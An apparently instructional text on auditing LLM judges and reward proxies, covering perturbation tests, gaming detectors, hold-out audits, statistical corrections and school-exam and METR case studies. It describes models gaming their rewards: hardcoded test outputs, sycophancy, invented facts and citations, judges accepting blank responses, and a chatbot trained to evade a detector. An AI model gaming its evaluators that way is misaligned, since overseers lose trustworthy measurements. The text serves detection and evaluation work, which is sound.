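Reading twenty items gives a 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one faulty item when 30 percent are faulty, but only a 64 percent chance when 5 percent are. Twenty items are enough to catch a broken pipeline, but the team needs to read more to find occasional faults, such as a "wrong" answer that happens to be right.

Controls made by a fixed rule are easier to check. Ballı took 50 sentences containing numbers and changed the first number in each, but deliberately made the program skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original found all 20 at no cost. However, this check shows only that the text changed. Changing "about 1,000 people" to "about 1,001 people" passes without making the answer worse, so someone still has to read a sample.

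### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test starts from a real output and changes one aspect of it to see what the score depends on. If a reply loses most of its score when its headings disappear, and little when its facts become wrong, then the score mostly reflects the headings. The test has four steps:

1. Record the reply's score.
2. Make several versions with a different format but the same content and about the same length, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. Score them, and subtract their average from the original score. Call the result the format effect.
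3. Make several versions with the same format but worse content. Score these as well, and call the drop the content effect.
4. Compare the two effects.

Suppose a reply scores 8.2. Rewritten in plain paragraphs, it averages 6.2, and with three true statements replaced by false ones, it averages 7.7. The format effect is 2.0 and the content effect is only 0.5, so a person should look at the reply. Another reply might have a format effect of 0.3 and a content effect of 1.5, which is roughly what we want.

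The test doesn't need new labels, but someone has to check that each change had the intended effect. The tester should also use replies of the usual length, because a model's preference can reverse with length. In Ballı's data, DeepSeek preferred very short answers, such as single words, without a bullet point, but chose the bulleted version 81 percent of the time once answers reached 16 words.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

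Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this comparison into a single number:

G = format effect / (format effect + content effect).

They flag a reply when G exceeds 0.6. In the first example above, G is 0.8, and in the second it is about 0.17.

When an effect is negative, the formula can give a value of G outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the format effect is +0.31 and the content effect is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6. It is safer to look at the two effects side by side.

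The content step is also weaker than it should be. Akter and colleagues paraphrase the reply or extract its key points, and require the new version to keep nearly the same meaning. A good judge should give a faithful paraphrase almost the same score as the original, so an excellent reply can have a content effect near zero and a high G. Planting errors, as in the steps above, avoids this problem.

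Even a large format effect doesn't prove that the original score was too high. The paper's proof that a high G implies overrating depends on an unstated assumption that the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted version. If a judge unfairly penalises plain paragraphs, the original score may be right even when the format effect is large.

The main results come from reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task, such as a video game, by collecting rewards. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes (single runs of a task) from 15 environments and judged that the program had gamed its reward in 21.3 percent of them. In a typical case, a racing boat circles to collect points and never finishes the race. The detector caught 81.7 percent of the gamed episodes (its recall), and 78.4 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision).

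Those figures are for a combination of six detectors, so they don't show how well perturbations alone would work. Some of the detectors also compare the reward with the true objective, and a team that could measure the true objective in every episode would have little need for a proxy.

For language models, Akter and colleagues had people label 1,200 pairs of replies across four tasks, with GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B as the judge. The paper reports a precision of 74.2 percent and a recall of 78.6 percent, but other tables in it put the overall figures at 71.7 and 75.2 percent. The lower figures are more plausible, because the higher ones match those for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of the eight task-and-judge combinations, and so can't be the average of all eight.

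Here too the detector is a combination, and one of its three parts tracks the agreement between judge scores and human ratings. Separate results for two of the parts are more revealing:

| Kind of gaming | Caught by perturbations alone | Caught by tracking agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% |
| Confidently invented facts | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 11.7% | 67.1% |
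| Made-up citations | 18.3% | 71.4% |

Turning bullet points into paragraphs leaves an invented fact in place, so the score stays high and the measured effect of format stays small. Perturbation tests only detect gaming of the features that the tester varies, and the most harmful kinds of gaming often involve other features.

### What precision means when gaming is rare

A precision of 78.4 percent sounds as if most alarms will be correct anywhere. But precision depends on how common gaming is, and in this dataset it was very common. Out of 2,156 episodes, about 459 were gamed, and the detector caught about 375 of them. For 78.4 percent of its alarms to be correct, it must have raised about 478 in total, so about 103 were false. There were 1,697 honest episodes, which makes the false alarm rate about 6.1 percent. (An appendix mentions an overall false positive rate of 18 percent, but that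 would put the precision at about 55 percent.)

Now suppose that the recall and the false alarm rate stay the same while gaming gets rarer. For 10,000 outputs:

| Share of outputs gamed | Gamed outputs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 1,740 | 480 | 78% |
| 10% | 817 | 549 | 60% |
| 5% | 409 | 580 | 41% |
| 1% | 82 | 604 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 609 | 1% |

If 1 percent of outputs are gamed, seven out of eight alarms are false. The detector flags about 6.9 percent of all outputs, so a team that counted every alarm as gaming would overestimate the amount of gaming sevenfold. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 6.1 to about 0.8 percent.

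The alarms are still useful for deciding which outputs to read. A person would have to read about 100 random outputs to find one that was gamed, but only about eight flagged ones. The alarms are less suited to automatic penalties, because at this rate most penalties would fall on outputs that weren't gamed.

Gaming can also be common. Late in the training runs of Beigi and colleagues, between 26 and 42 percent of outputs fell in the region that the Auditor associated with exploits. A model trained hard against its scorer may therefore game it at least as often as the programs in the dataset did, while a model never trained against the scorer may almost never game it in its ordinary replies. The same alarm is much more likely to be correct for the first model. The team can estimate the rate of gaming by labelling a random sample of all outputs, whether or not they raised an alarm.

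The assumption that the error rates stay the same is doubtful. In Akter and colleagues' tests, recall fell from 78.6 to 68.7 percent and false alarms rose from 5.1 to 12.3 percent when a chatbot trained with knowledge of the perturbation test tried to evade it.

### When a search finds nothing

Failed attempts to exploit a proxy don't prove that it has no weaknesses, however many there are. Ten responses without content make a reasonable first test, and a judge that fails it needs work, but one that passes may still accept other responses of this kind. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) replaced a fixed list of ten with an automated search on six open-weight judges. The fixed list got wrong responses accepted 54 to 72 percent of the time, while the search exceeded 90 percent in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

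A clean result on one kind of material may not carry over to another. General-Verifier accepted 4.6 percent of the empty responses on general-knowledge questions, but on a set of mathematics problems it accepted a single blank space 66.8 percent of the time. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor has a similar limit. When they trained it on sycophancy and tested it on excessive length, or the reverse, it ranked a genuine reply above an exploit 75 to 77 percent of the time. When either the training or the test involved code gaming, the figure fell to between 55 and 62 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

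Once a team has fixed every weakness on its list, the list no longer works as an independent test. The team should therefore leave at least one kind of attack out of the repairs and try it afterwards. Akter and colleagues similarly tested their detector on three kinds of rewording that they had not used to tune it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.734 to 0.709. All three kinds preserved the meaning of the text, so the result doesn't extend to attacks that rely on false content.

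When testers search for bad inputs that score well and find none, their report should state what kinds of input they tried, how many attempts they made, and which version of the judge they tested. The judges in these attacks date from 2025 or earlier. The best of them, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, rarely accepted an empty response, but *AdvJudge-Zero* ran its stronger search only on open-weight models. A team that relies on a newer commercial judge would have to run such a search itself.

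## Designing a hold-out audit

A hold-out audit compares the proxy with labels, tests or tasks that were not used to calibrate the proxy or develop the system it scores. If an engineer reads the failures in a hold-out set and then rewrites the chatbot's instructions, that set has been used in development, even if no model was trained on it. The audit complements a search for exploits, because testers find only the kinds they think of, while a random sample can contain any kind of failure that users encounter.

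### What to hold back

| Held back | Failure it can expose | Failure it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels on new outputs | A score means something different for a new source or period | Mistakes that the raters share with the judge |
| Extra unit tests for the same problems | Code written to pass only the tests the model could see | Solutions memorised from training data |
| New tasks | Skill that doesn't extend beyond familiar tasks | Mistakes the proxy makes on old and new tasks alike |
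| A second metric | Errors peculiar to the first metric | Errors that both metrics make |

The choice of audit depends on what the team suspects. Suppose a coding model writes the expected outputs straight into its programs. Extra tests on the old tasks will reveal this, but new tasks won't if the model can see their tests too, because it will copy those outputs as well. A second metric takes the least effort, since a team can run it on every output, but the team will need labels to settle which metric is right when the two disagree.

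### How many labels it takes to find a rare failure

Suppose 1 percent of outputs are bad in a way the proxy misses. A team that labels 100 random outputs will see none of them 37 percent of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. The chance of missing every bad output depends on the failure rate and the number of labels:

| True failure rate | 100 labels | 200 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
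| 5% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 37% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

The same arithmetic gives the highest failure rate that a clean audit still allows. With 200 labels and no failures, the 95 percent limit is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5 percent.

An audit large enough to check an average can be far too small to rule out rare failures. If an audit finds no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of labels, which is 1.5 percent for 200 labels. For a chatbot that sends a million replies a day, that limit allows up to 15,000 bad replies daily. A single failure among the 200 raises the limit to about 2.4 percent. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 labels with no failures.

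### A stratified audit of 10,000 outputs

A team is more likely to find failures if it samples more heavily where it expects them. Selection favours outputs that the judge overrates, so the highest-scoring outputs deserve extra labels. Suppose the team has scored 10,000 outputs and can label 200. A simple random sample would include only about two of the 100 highest-scoring outputs. The team could instead label 50 outputs drawn at random from those 100 and 150 drawn at random from the remaining 9,900.

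If ten of the top 100 outputs are exploits, the simple random sample would miss all ten in 82 percent of audits, while the stratified sample would miss all ten in less than 0.1 percent.

The team again weights each label by the inverse of its labelling rate:

- top group: 100 / 50 = 2 outputs per label
- everything else: 9,900 / 150 = 66 outputs per label.

Suppose the average residual is −0.30 in the top group and −0.01 in the rest. The weighted average is

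(50 × 2 × (−0.30) + 150 × 66 × (−0.01)) / 10,000 = −0.013.

Without the weights, the average would be −0.083, more than six times too large, because the top group makes up a quarter of the labels but only a hundredth of the outputs.

Sampling the top more heavily makes the estimate of the overall average slightly less precise. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of that average rises from 0.018 to 0.020. The team is also a little more likely to miss problems elsewhere. If 1 percent of the other 9,900 outputs are bad, a sample of 150 will miss all of them 22 percent of the time, up from 13 percent. Heavier sampling at the top is still usually worthwhile for a team that shows users only the highest-scoring replies or trains on them.

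### Correcting the estimate with the audit labels

An audit of chatbot B found an average residual of −0.12, and a t-test used that number to reject the calibrated mean of 0.78. The same number can repair the mean:

corrected mean = mean of f(S) over all scored outputs + average residual of the labelled outputs

0.66 = 0.78 + (−0.12).

Statisticians call this an augmented estimator. The correction works however wrong the calibration is, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs the team wants to describe. For a stratified audit, the second term is the weighted average residual.

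The scores still make the estimate of B's mean more precise after the correction. Suppose the team has scored 10,000 of B's replies and labelled 100 of them, and that the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.20 and are uncorrelated with the residuals. The 100 labels alone would give a standard error of 0.032. Adding the scores lowers it to 0.025, which would take 164 labels without them.

If the labels are a random sample, it is safer to correct every source and report the wider interval than to correct only the sources that fail the t-test. Correcting only those sources leaves undetected biases in place. A source with a bias of −0.05 passes an audit of 100 labels about half the time, and the team would then report the uncorrected mean.

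Landesberg and Narayan use an augmented estimator even for the source that supplied the calibration. A calibration's residuals average zero on the sample used to fit it, so they predict each labelled reply with a curve fitted without that reply's group. For a source that fails the audit, they recommend against reporting a level by default, even though a correction is available, because the correction fixes only the mean.

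Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, applies the same correction directly to the judge's raw scores, which have to be on the same scale as the labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with a tuned version called PPI++:

estimate = mean label + λ × (mean score of unlabelled outputs − mean score of labelled outputs).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The better the judge predicts the labels, the larger the best λ. When labels and verdicts are both yes or no, PPI++ with the best λ is provably as precise as any standard method can be in large samples. On finer scales, a flexible calibration curve can be more precise, because the relation between scores and labels may not be a straight line.

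### The Rogan–Gladen correction for yes-or-no judges

An older method comes from medical testing, where Rogan and Gladen (1978) used it to estimate how many people have a disease from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for LLM judges. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of right answers that the judge passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Then

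estimated accuracy = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so J is 0.60. If 60 percent of a chatbot's answers are right, the judge passes 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 66 percent of them. The formula recovers the truth:

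(0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.60.

Rogan–Gladen is more accurate than the other two methods when the team moves to harder questions and the judge's error rates stay the same. If only 30 percent of the new answers are right, the judge passes 48 percent. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.48 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.30, which is correct. PPI with the old labels subtracts the old excess of 6 points and gets 0.42, while a calibration fitted on the old labels predicts 0.48.

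The calibration fails because it relies on how often a passed answer is right, which depends on the share of all answers that are right. Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the judge passes right answers and rejects wrong ones, so they needn't change when right answers become rarer. Labels from the harder questions would fix the other two methods, but a team doesn't always have them.

### When the judge's error rates differ between models

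Rogan–Gladen fails when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose the judge's specificity is only 0.60 for chatbot B, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more convincing. If 60 percent of B's answers are right, the judge passes 70 percent, and the formula with the old error rates estimates that 67 percent are right. The pass rate is 4 percentage points higher than the old error rates would produce, and the formula divides that excess by J. With the old J of 0.60, the estimate is 6.7 points too high. With a J of 0.20, it would be 20 points too high.

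*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Fiedler had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. On the biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Reusing one set of error rates for both models in a setting like this produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. In his simulations, a large enough difference in J made the corrected comparison less accurate than one based on the raw verdicts.

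Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference. This requires labels from each model, which cancels some of the savings from reusing old ones. He also warns that a difference near zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80 for chatbot B, but 0.90 and 0.70 for chatbot A. J is 0.60 for both, but if 60 percent of B's answers are right, using A's error rates would put that share at 43 percent. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

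### The comparison on 9,999 preference pairs

Landesberg and Narayan compared their calibration with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena. Both methods estimated how often the first reply won, using the same numbers of labels. GPT-4o mini was the judge and had an average J of 0.41.

| Method | Typical error | Half-width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
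| Calibration of the continuous score | 0.004 | 0.015 | 96.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen, best cutoff | 0.061 | 0.136 | 98.9% |

They say the gap arises because Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which magnifies every sampling error, and turns the judge's continuous score into a yes or no, which discards information.

Those reasons are sound, but they can't easily explain a ninefold difference in width. The formulas of Chen and colleagues imply that a judge with a J of 0.41 should make the Rogan–Gladen interval about two and a half times as wide as the best possible interval when unlabelled pairs are plentiful. The continuous score could explain the rest only if it predicted the votes almost perfectly, which is implausible for a judge this weak.

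A further test suggests another explanation, that the error comes from a difference in win rates between the calibration sample and the test set. Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of first-reply wins in the calibration sample and left the test set at about 51 percent. The calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low when first replies won 30 percent of the calibration sample and 0.14 too high when they won 70 percent. The Rogan–Gladen estimate's average bias stayed below 0.007 throughout.

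In both directions, the calibrated estimate was about 70 percent of the way from the true share to the calibration sample's share. With a weak judge, the estimate stays close to the average of the calibration labels. So if the calibration and test sets in the main comparison happened to have nearly equal shares, the calibrated estimate would have looked very accurate with almost any judge. When the later test had no shift, the typical errors were 0.009 and 0.032, a gap much closer to what the formulas predict.

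Results on other Arena votes also show that a weak judge adds little. Chen and colleagues used 10 percent of the votes as labels, or about 41 to 49 per pair of models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Their 90 percent intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula, the same labels without any judge would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so even with PPI++, the better of the two methods, the judges contributed practically nothing.

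A team that can label a random sample of the outputs it wants to describe should use the augmented estimator or PPI++, and compare the resulting confidence interval with the one from the labels alone. Rogan–Gladen is better when the only labels come from a sample with a different share of right answers, such as a queue of user complaints, and there is good reason to think the judge's error rates are the same in that sample as in the outputs the team wants to describe.

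### Dividing a budget between scores and labels

The augmented estimate has two sources of noise. More scored outputs reduce one, and more labels reduce the other. If n outputs have scores and m of those have labels, the variance is roughly

a/n + b/m,

where a and b measure how noisy each part is. An extra dollar spent on scores, at a cost of c per score, lowers the variance by a/(n² × c). An extra dollar spent on labels, at a cost of C per label, lowers it by b/(m² × C). The budget is best spent when these are equal, which gives the square-root rule:

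m/n = √(c/C) × √(b/a).

Landesberg and Narayan work through an example from their Arena data. A judge score costs 0.064 times as much as a GPT-5 label. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, about 90 percent of the variance comes from the calibration, which depends on the labels. So

b/a = (0.90 × 50) / (0.10 × 1,000) = 0.45

m/n = √0.064 × √0.45 ≈ 0.17.

The team labeled 5 percent of outputs, but the best share to label is 17 percent. For the same money as 1,000 scores and 50 labels, it could have bought about 488 scores and 83 labels. This would have cut the variance by a quarter and the standard error by about 14 percent, a modest gain given how far the team's split was from the best one.

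A team can check its split without a formula by comparing the labels' share of the variance with their share of the spending. The two shares are equal at the best split. In the example, labels accounted for 90 percent of the variance but 44 percent of the spending, so the team should have bought more of them.

The best share of labels falls only with the square root of their cost, so expensive labels remain worth buying. If each label cost 100 times as much, the best share would fall tenfold, to 1.7 percent. If one calibration serves five sources on the same prompts, the best ratio of labels to prompts rises by a factor of √5, to about 38 percent. This assumes that the calibration is valid for all five, and checking that takes labels from each source. The rule minimises only the noise in an average, so it may recommend far too few labels for finding rare failures.

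### How an audit wears out

Each time a team acts on an audit's result, the audit set becomes a little less independent. Using the audit set to pick the best of many versions also inflates the winner's result. If 50 versions of a judge's instructions each truly agree with 80 percent of human verdicts, and their mistakes are unrelated, the best will typically appear to agree 86 percent of the time when the team checks them all against the same 200 labels.

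Reporting only an overall score can still reveal a lot about the hold-out labels if people can request it often enough. Suppose someone who knows nothing about 200 yes-or-no labels submits 100 sets of random guesses and learns only the accuracy of each. If they reverse every set that scored below 50 percent and then take a majority vote across all 100, the vote will match about 71 percent of the hold-out labels, although it would be right only half the time on new items.

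Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout*. The team keeps a working set that it may examine freely and a hold-out set behind a small program:

1. The team asks for some average, such as a judge's accuracy.
2. The program computes it on both sets.
3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns only the working set's result. The team learns almost nothing new about the hold-out set.
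4. If they differ by more, the program returns the hold-out result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the team needs a new hold-out set.

Most questions therefore use none of the budget, and only those where the working set was misleading draw on it. But the noise has to be large enough to hide individual labels, and on a set of 200 it would also hide the differences most teams care about, so the method suits large hold-out sets. A team with a small one should save it for final decisions, count how often it has been used, and replace it regularly.

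The reusable hold-out protects a fixed set of data from overfitting, but it doesn't stop a developer from learning which kinds of task an evaluator likes and neglecting everything else. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer, who may know others.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer's best strategy is to prepare for that list, and no scoring rule can guarantee good performance on tasks outside it. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a hidden set, the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up. These may include important tasks the evaluator has never heard of, because the developer doesn't know which tasks the evaluator knows about.

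Repeating the evaluation wears this advantage away. If each round reveals k tasks and there are N possible tasks, the limit on the harm from specialisation after t rounds is

k × t / (k × t + N)

as a share of its maximum. With 400 possible tasks and four revealed per round, the limit is 9 percent after ten rounds. With 32 per round it is 44 percent. But a score based on four tasks has nearly three times the standard error of one based on 32, so the evaluator has to choose between a noisy result and a leaky one.

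Updating the hidden set relieves this tension. If the evaluator moves a tenth of its sampling towards neglected areas each round, what the developer learned more than about ten rounds ago is out of date, and the limits stay near 9 and 44 percent instead of climbing towards 100. Truong and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which they say is the default for many benchmarks.

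The theory gives upper limits, not forecasts, and it depends on what the developer believes. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator tests only familiar tasks has no reason to prepare for others. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the evaluator's work, and new tasks arrive slowly. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of language model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

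### Random mistakes in the reference label

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. If raters make random mistakes that average zero, the average residual is still unbiased but less precise. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25 with perfect labels, and the raters add noise with a standard deviation of 0.20. The combined standard deviation is √(0.25² + 0.20²) = 0.32, so the audit needs 64 percent more labels for the same precision.

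When the goal is an average, money is better spent on rating more replies once than on having two people rate each reply, although a second rating does reduce this noise. With 200 ratings, rating 200 replies once gives a standard error of 0.023, while rating 100 replies twice gives 0.029. Repeat ratings are more useful for measuring the noise. The variance of the difference between two independent ratings of the same reply is twice the noise variance, so a small batch of repeats is enough for a rough estimate.

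Random mistakes do more damage when the label is yes or no and failures are rare. Suppose 1 percent of outputs are bad and raters give the wrong verdict 5 percent of the time. The audit will report a failure rate of

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9 percent,

nearly six times the truth. Out of 200 labels, about ten would be false alarms and two would be real failures. An expert can recheck all twelve in an afternoon. The expert should also recheck some of the outputs that passed, because raters can miss failures too. If they notice only 80 percent of the bad outputs, then 200 clean labels allow a failure rate of 1.9 percent instead of 1.5.

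### Biases that the judge and the reference share

An audit can't detect a bias that the reference label shares with the judge, and buying more of the same labels only makes the wrong answer more precise. If both overrate B's replies by 0.12, the two errors cancel:

average of (Y − f(S)) = average of (Y* − f(S)) + average of (Y − Y*),

0 = −0.12 + 0.12.

The Arena study is exposed to this risk because GPT-5 and the judge came from the same company and had the same instructions. The labels also had some random noise, because GPT-5 ran at a setting that makes its grades vary from one run to the next. Landesberg and Narayan didn't have it grade any reply twice. Regrading 500 replies would have measured that noise and cost about $1.10 at their prices. It wouldn't have revealed a bias that GPT-5 shares with GPT-4.1 nano, because the bias would be there every time.

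Blinding removes one way the judge's errors can get into the reference ratings. Raters shouldn't see the judge's score or the name of the source, and they should see replies from different sources in random order. If raters who saw the judge's score moved their own ratings 40 percent of the way towards the calibrated prediction, B's average residual would shrink from −0.12 to about −0.07, and the proxy would look better than it is. Raters may still recognise a chatbot from its style, and blinding doesn't remove preferences they already share with the judge.

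Expert review can catch mistakes that ordinary raters can't see. A user and the judge may both like a confident medical answer, while a doctor would notice that the dose is wrong. The experts need time and access to sources. They should assess whether the reply serves its purpose before they see any checklist the judge used, so that they don't miss the same things it does. It also helps to have two experts work separately and to keep their original ratings, because a single agreed verdict hides how often they disagreed.

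Experts are expensive, but they don't have to replace the cheaper reference. The augmented estimator works with another layer. Suppose a cheap judge scores 10,000 of B's replies, a stronger model labels a random 2,000 of them, and experts rate a random 100 of those 2,000. If the experts' ratings average 0.05 below the stronger model's labels on the same 100 replies, then

B's mean = 0.78 − 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.61.

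If the differences between experts and the stronger model have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is about 0.03, and nearly all of it comes from the 100 expert ratings.

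## What hold-out audits have found in school exams and AI benchmarks

Proxy scores were a problem in school exams long before they were a problem in language models. When a government rewards schools for exam results, teachers have a reason to raise the results whether or not pupils learn more. Researchers have checked these results against a second test that carries no reward. AI evaluators now make similar checks with hidden tests and expert reviewers.

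### Kentucky's state exam and the national test

In the 1990s, Kentucky tested its pupils with the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS) and promised teachers money if results improved. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics, but not everyone trusted these gains. Education Week (1998) obtained a draft report to state lawmakers whose authors were uncomfortable with rewarding or punishing schools unless the state changed the system. Under their advice, teachers would have waited at least two years for the money.

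In *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a 1998 report from the American research institute RAND, Koretz and Barron examined how much of the gains on KIRIS, Kentucky's state test, represented real learning and how much was inflation. Their hold-out was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes in each participating state. Kentucky's teachers earned nothing from NAEP results, so they had little reason to prepare pupils for it. The state's gains on KIRIS were much larger than its gains on NAEP.

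Suppose scores on a state's own exam rise by 0.40 standard deviations while its scores on the national test rise by 0.10. Only a quarter of the gain has carried over to the national test. The remaining 0.30 may not all be inflation, because pupils may have learned things that the state curriculum includes and the national test leaves out. The 0.30 is therefore closer to an upper limit on the inflation than to an estimate of it.

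Teachers' accounts also suggested that scores were inflated. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the exam than to better knowledge or skills.

A hold-out test can have problems of its own, as Kentucky's later NAEP results showed. The state's fourth graders scored higher in reading in 1998 than in 1994, but some pupils with disabilities had not taken the test. Excluding weak readers raises a sample's average even if no pupil's reading improves. According to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's exam and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Kentucky's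 pupils therefore probably made some real progress in those years, though KIRIS may still have exaggerated it.

### The Chicago retests

Kentucky's comparison can't tell coaching from cheating, because both raise the state's exam results and leave the national test mostly alone. Two economists looked for cheating directly, classroom by classroom. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, developed a method for finding teachers and administrators in Chicago who had tampered with their pupils' exams, for example by changing wrong answers to right ones. They looked for three things:

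- The class made an unusually large gain that year.
- The same pupils made an unusually small gain the next year, or fell back, because altered answer sheets leave no learning behind.
- The answers themselves looked odd. Many pupils might share an identical block of answers, for example, or miss the easy questions and get the hard ones right.

Serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, according to an estimate based on statistical patterns. No one had retested the pupils to check it.

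*Catching Cheating Teachers*, a working paper by Jacob and Levitt (2002), describes a retest for which the head of Chicago's public schools invited them to help choose classrooms. In spring 2002, about 100,000 pupils took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, which decided which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school. Three to four weeks later, district staff gave a different version of the test in 117 classrooms and guarded the answer sheets closely. Jacob and Levitt picked classrooms using that year's gains and answer patterns, because the next year's results weren't yet available to show whether the gains had faded.

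| Group | Classrooms | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain over the year | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Odd answers, ordinary gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous accusations | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | not retested | not retested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
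| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a school year. The most suspicious classrooms therefore lost more than a year of reading progress within a month.

The last two groups help rule out innocent explanations. Pupils may not have tried on the retest, because staff had told them it didn't count. But low effort should have lowered scores sharply in the random classrooms too, and they lost only 2.3 points. Regression to the mean is another possibility, because very large gains are usually partly luck. The classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers test for this. The comparison is fairest in maths, where the suspected classrooms and this group started with almost equal gains, 30.0 and 28.8. The suspected classrooms lost 10.7 points and the others lost 3.3. Neither luck nor low effort explains the 7.4-point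 difference well, and it amounts to about half a year's progress.

In reading, the suspected classrooms' initial gain was 8.2 points larger than the other group's, so one would expect their scores to fall further on the retest. Jacob and Levitt estimated from regressions that each extra point of gain adds at most about a quarter of a point to the fall. This accounts for roughly 2 of the 16.7 points separating the two groups on the retest.

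The comparison doesn't rule out coaching, because the retest was another version of the same exam. A class that had spent the year drilling Iowa questions would have kept its gain. Jacob and Levitt call the classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers "good teachers", but the retest shows only that their pupils could repeat the result on that exam. A different test, as in Kentucky, would be needed to find out whether they had learned more broadly.

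The retest also showed which warning signs were more reliable. Classrooms in the top 1 percent for missing easy questions and getting hard ones right lost about 10 points more than classrooms without that pattern. Identical blocks of answers, which look far more suspicious, predicted a loss of only 3 to 4 points, barely distinguishable from noise. The original method had given the two signs equal weight. The retest results, which served as reference labels, provided the only good reason to change the weights.

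The district then investigated 29 classrooms where scores had fallen especially far. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this exam.

### Code that passes the tests and people who won't accept it

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run programs by themselves, and most benchmarks grade them with unit tests. In a real project, an agent's work arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer has to approve before merging it into the code. The maintainer cares whether the change works and whether other people can read it and build on it.

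METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and METR graded its work with the tests that the human author of each original change had written. The agent passed all of them in 38 percent of runs. It never saw the tests, so it couldn't have tailored its code to them. (In several runs it found the human's finished solution online, and METR excluded those.)

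METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that a maintainer could not merge any of them without substantial extra work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and a result of none in four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 53 percent. The reasons for rejection are more informative. All four submissions that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three were poorly documented, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each one. The people who originally did the tasks had taken 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work was still useful.

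METR (2026) followed this in March with a much larger study, this time with the projects' own maintainers as reviewers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 of the issues. METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI.

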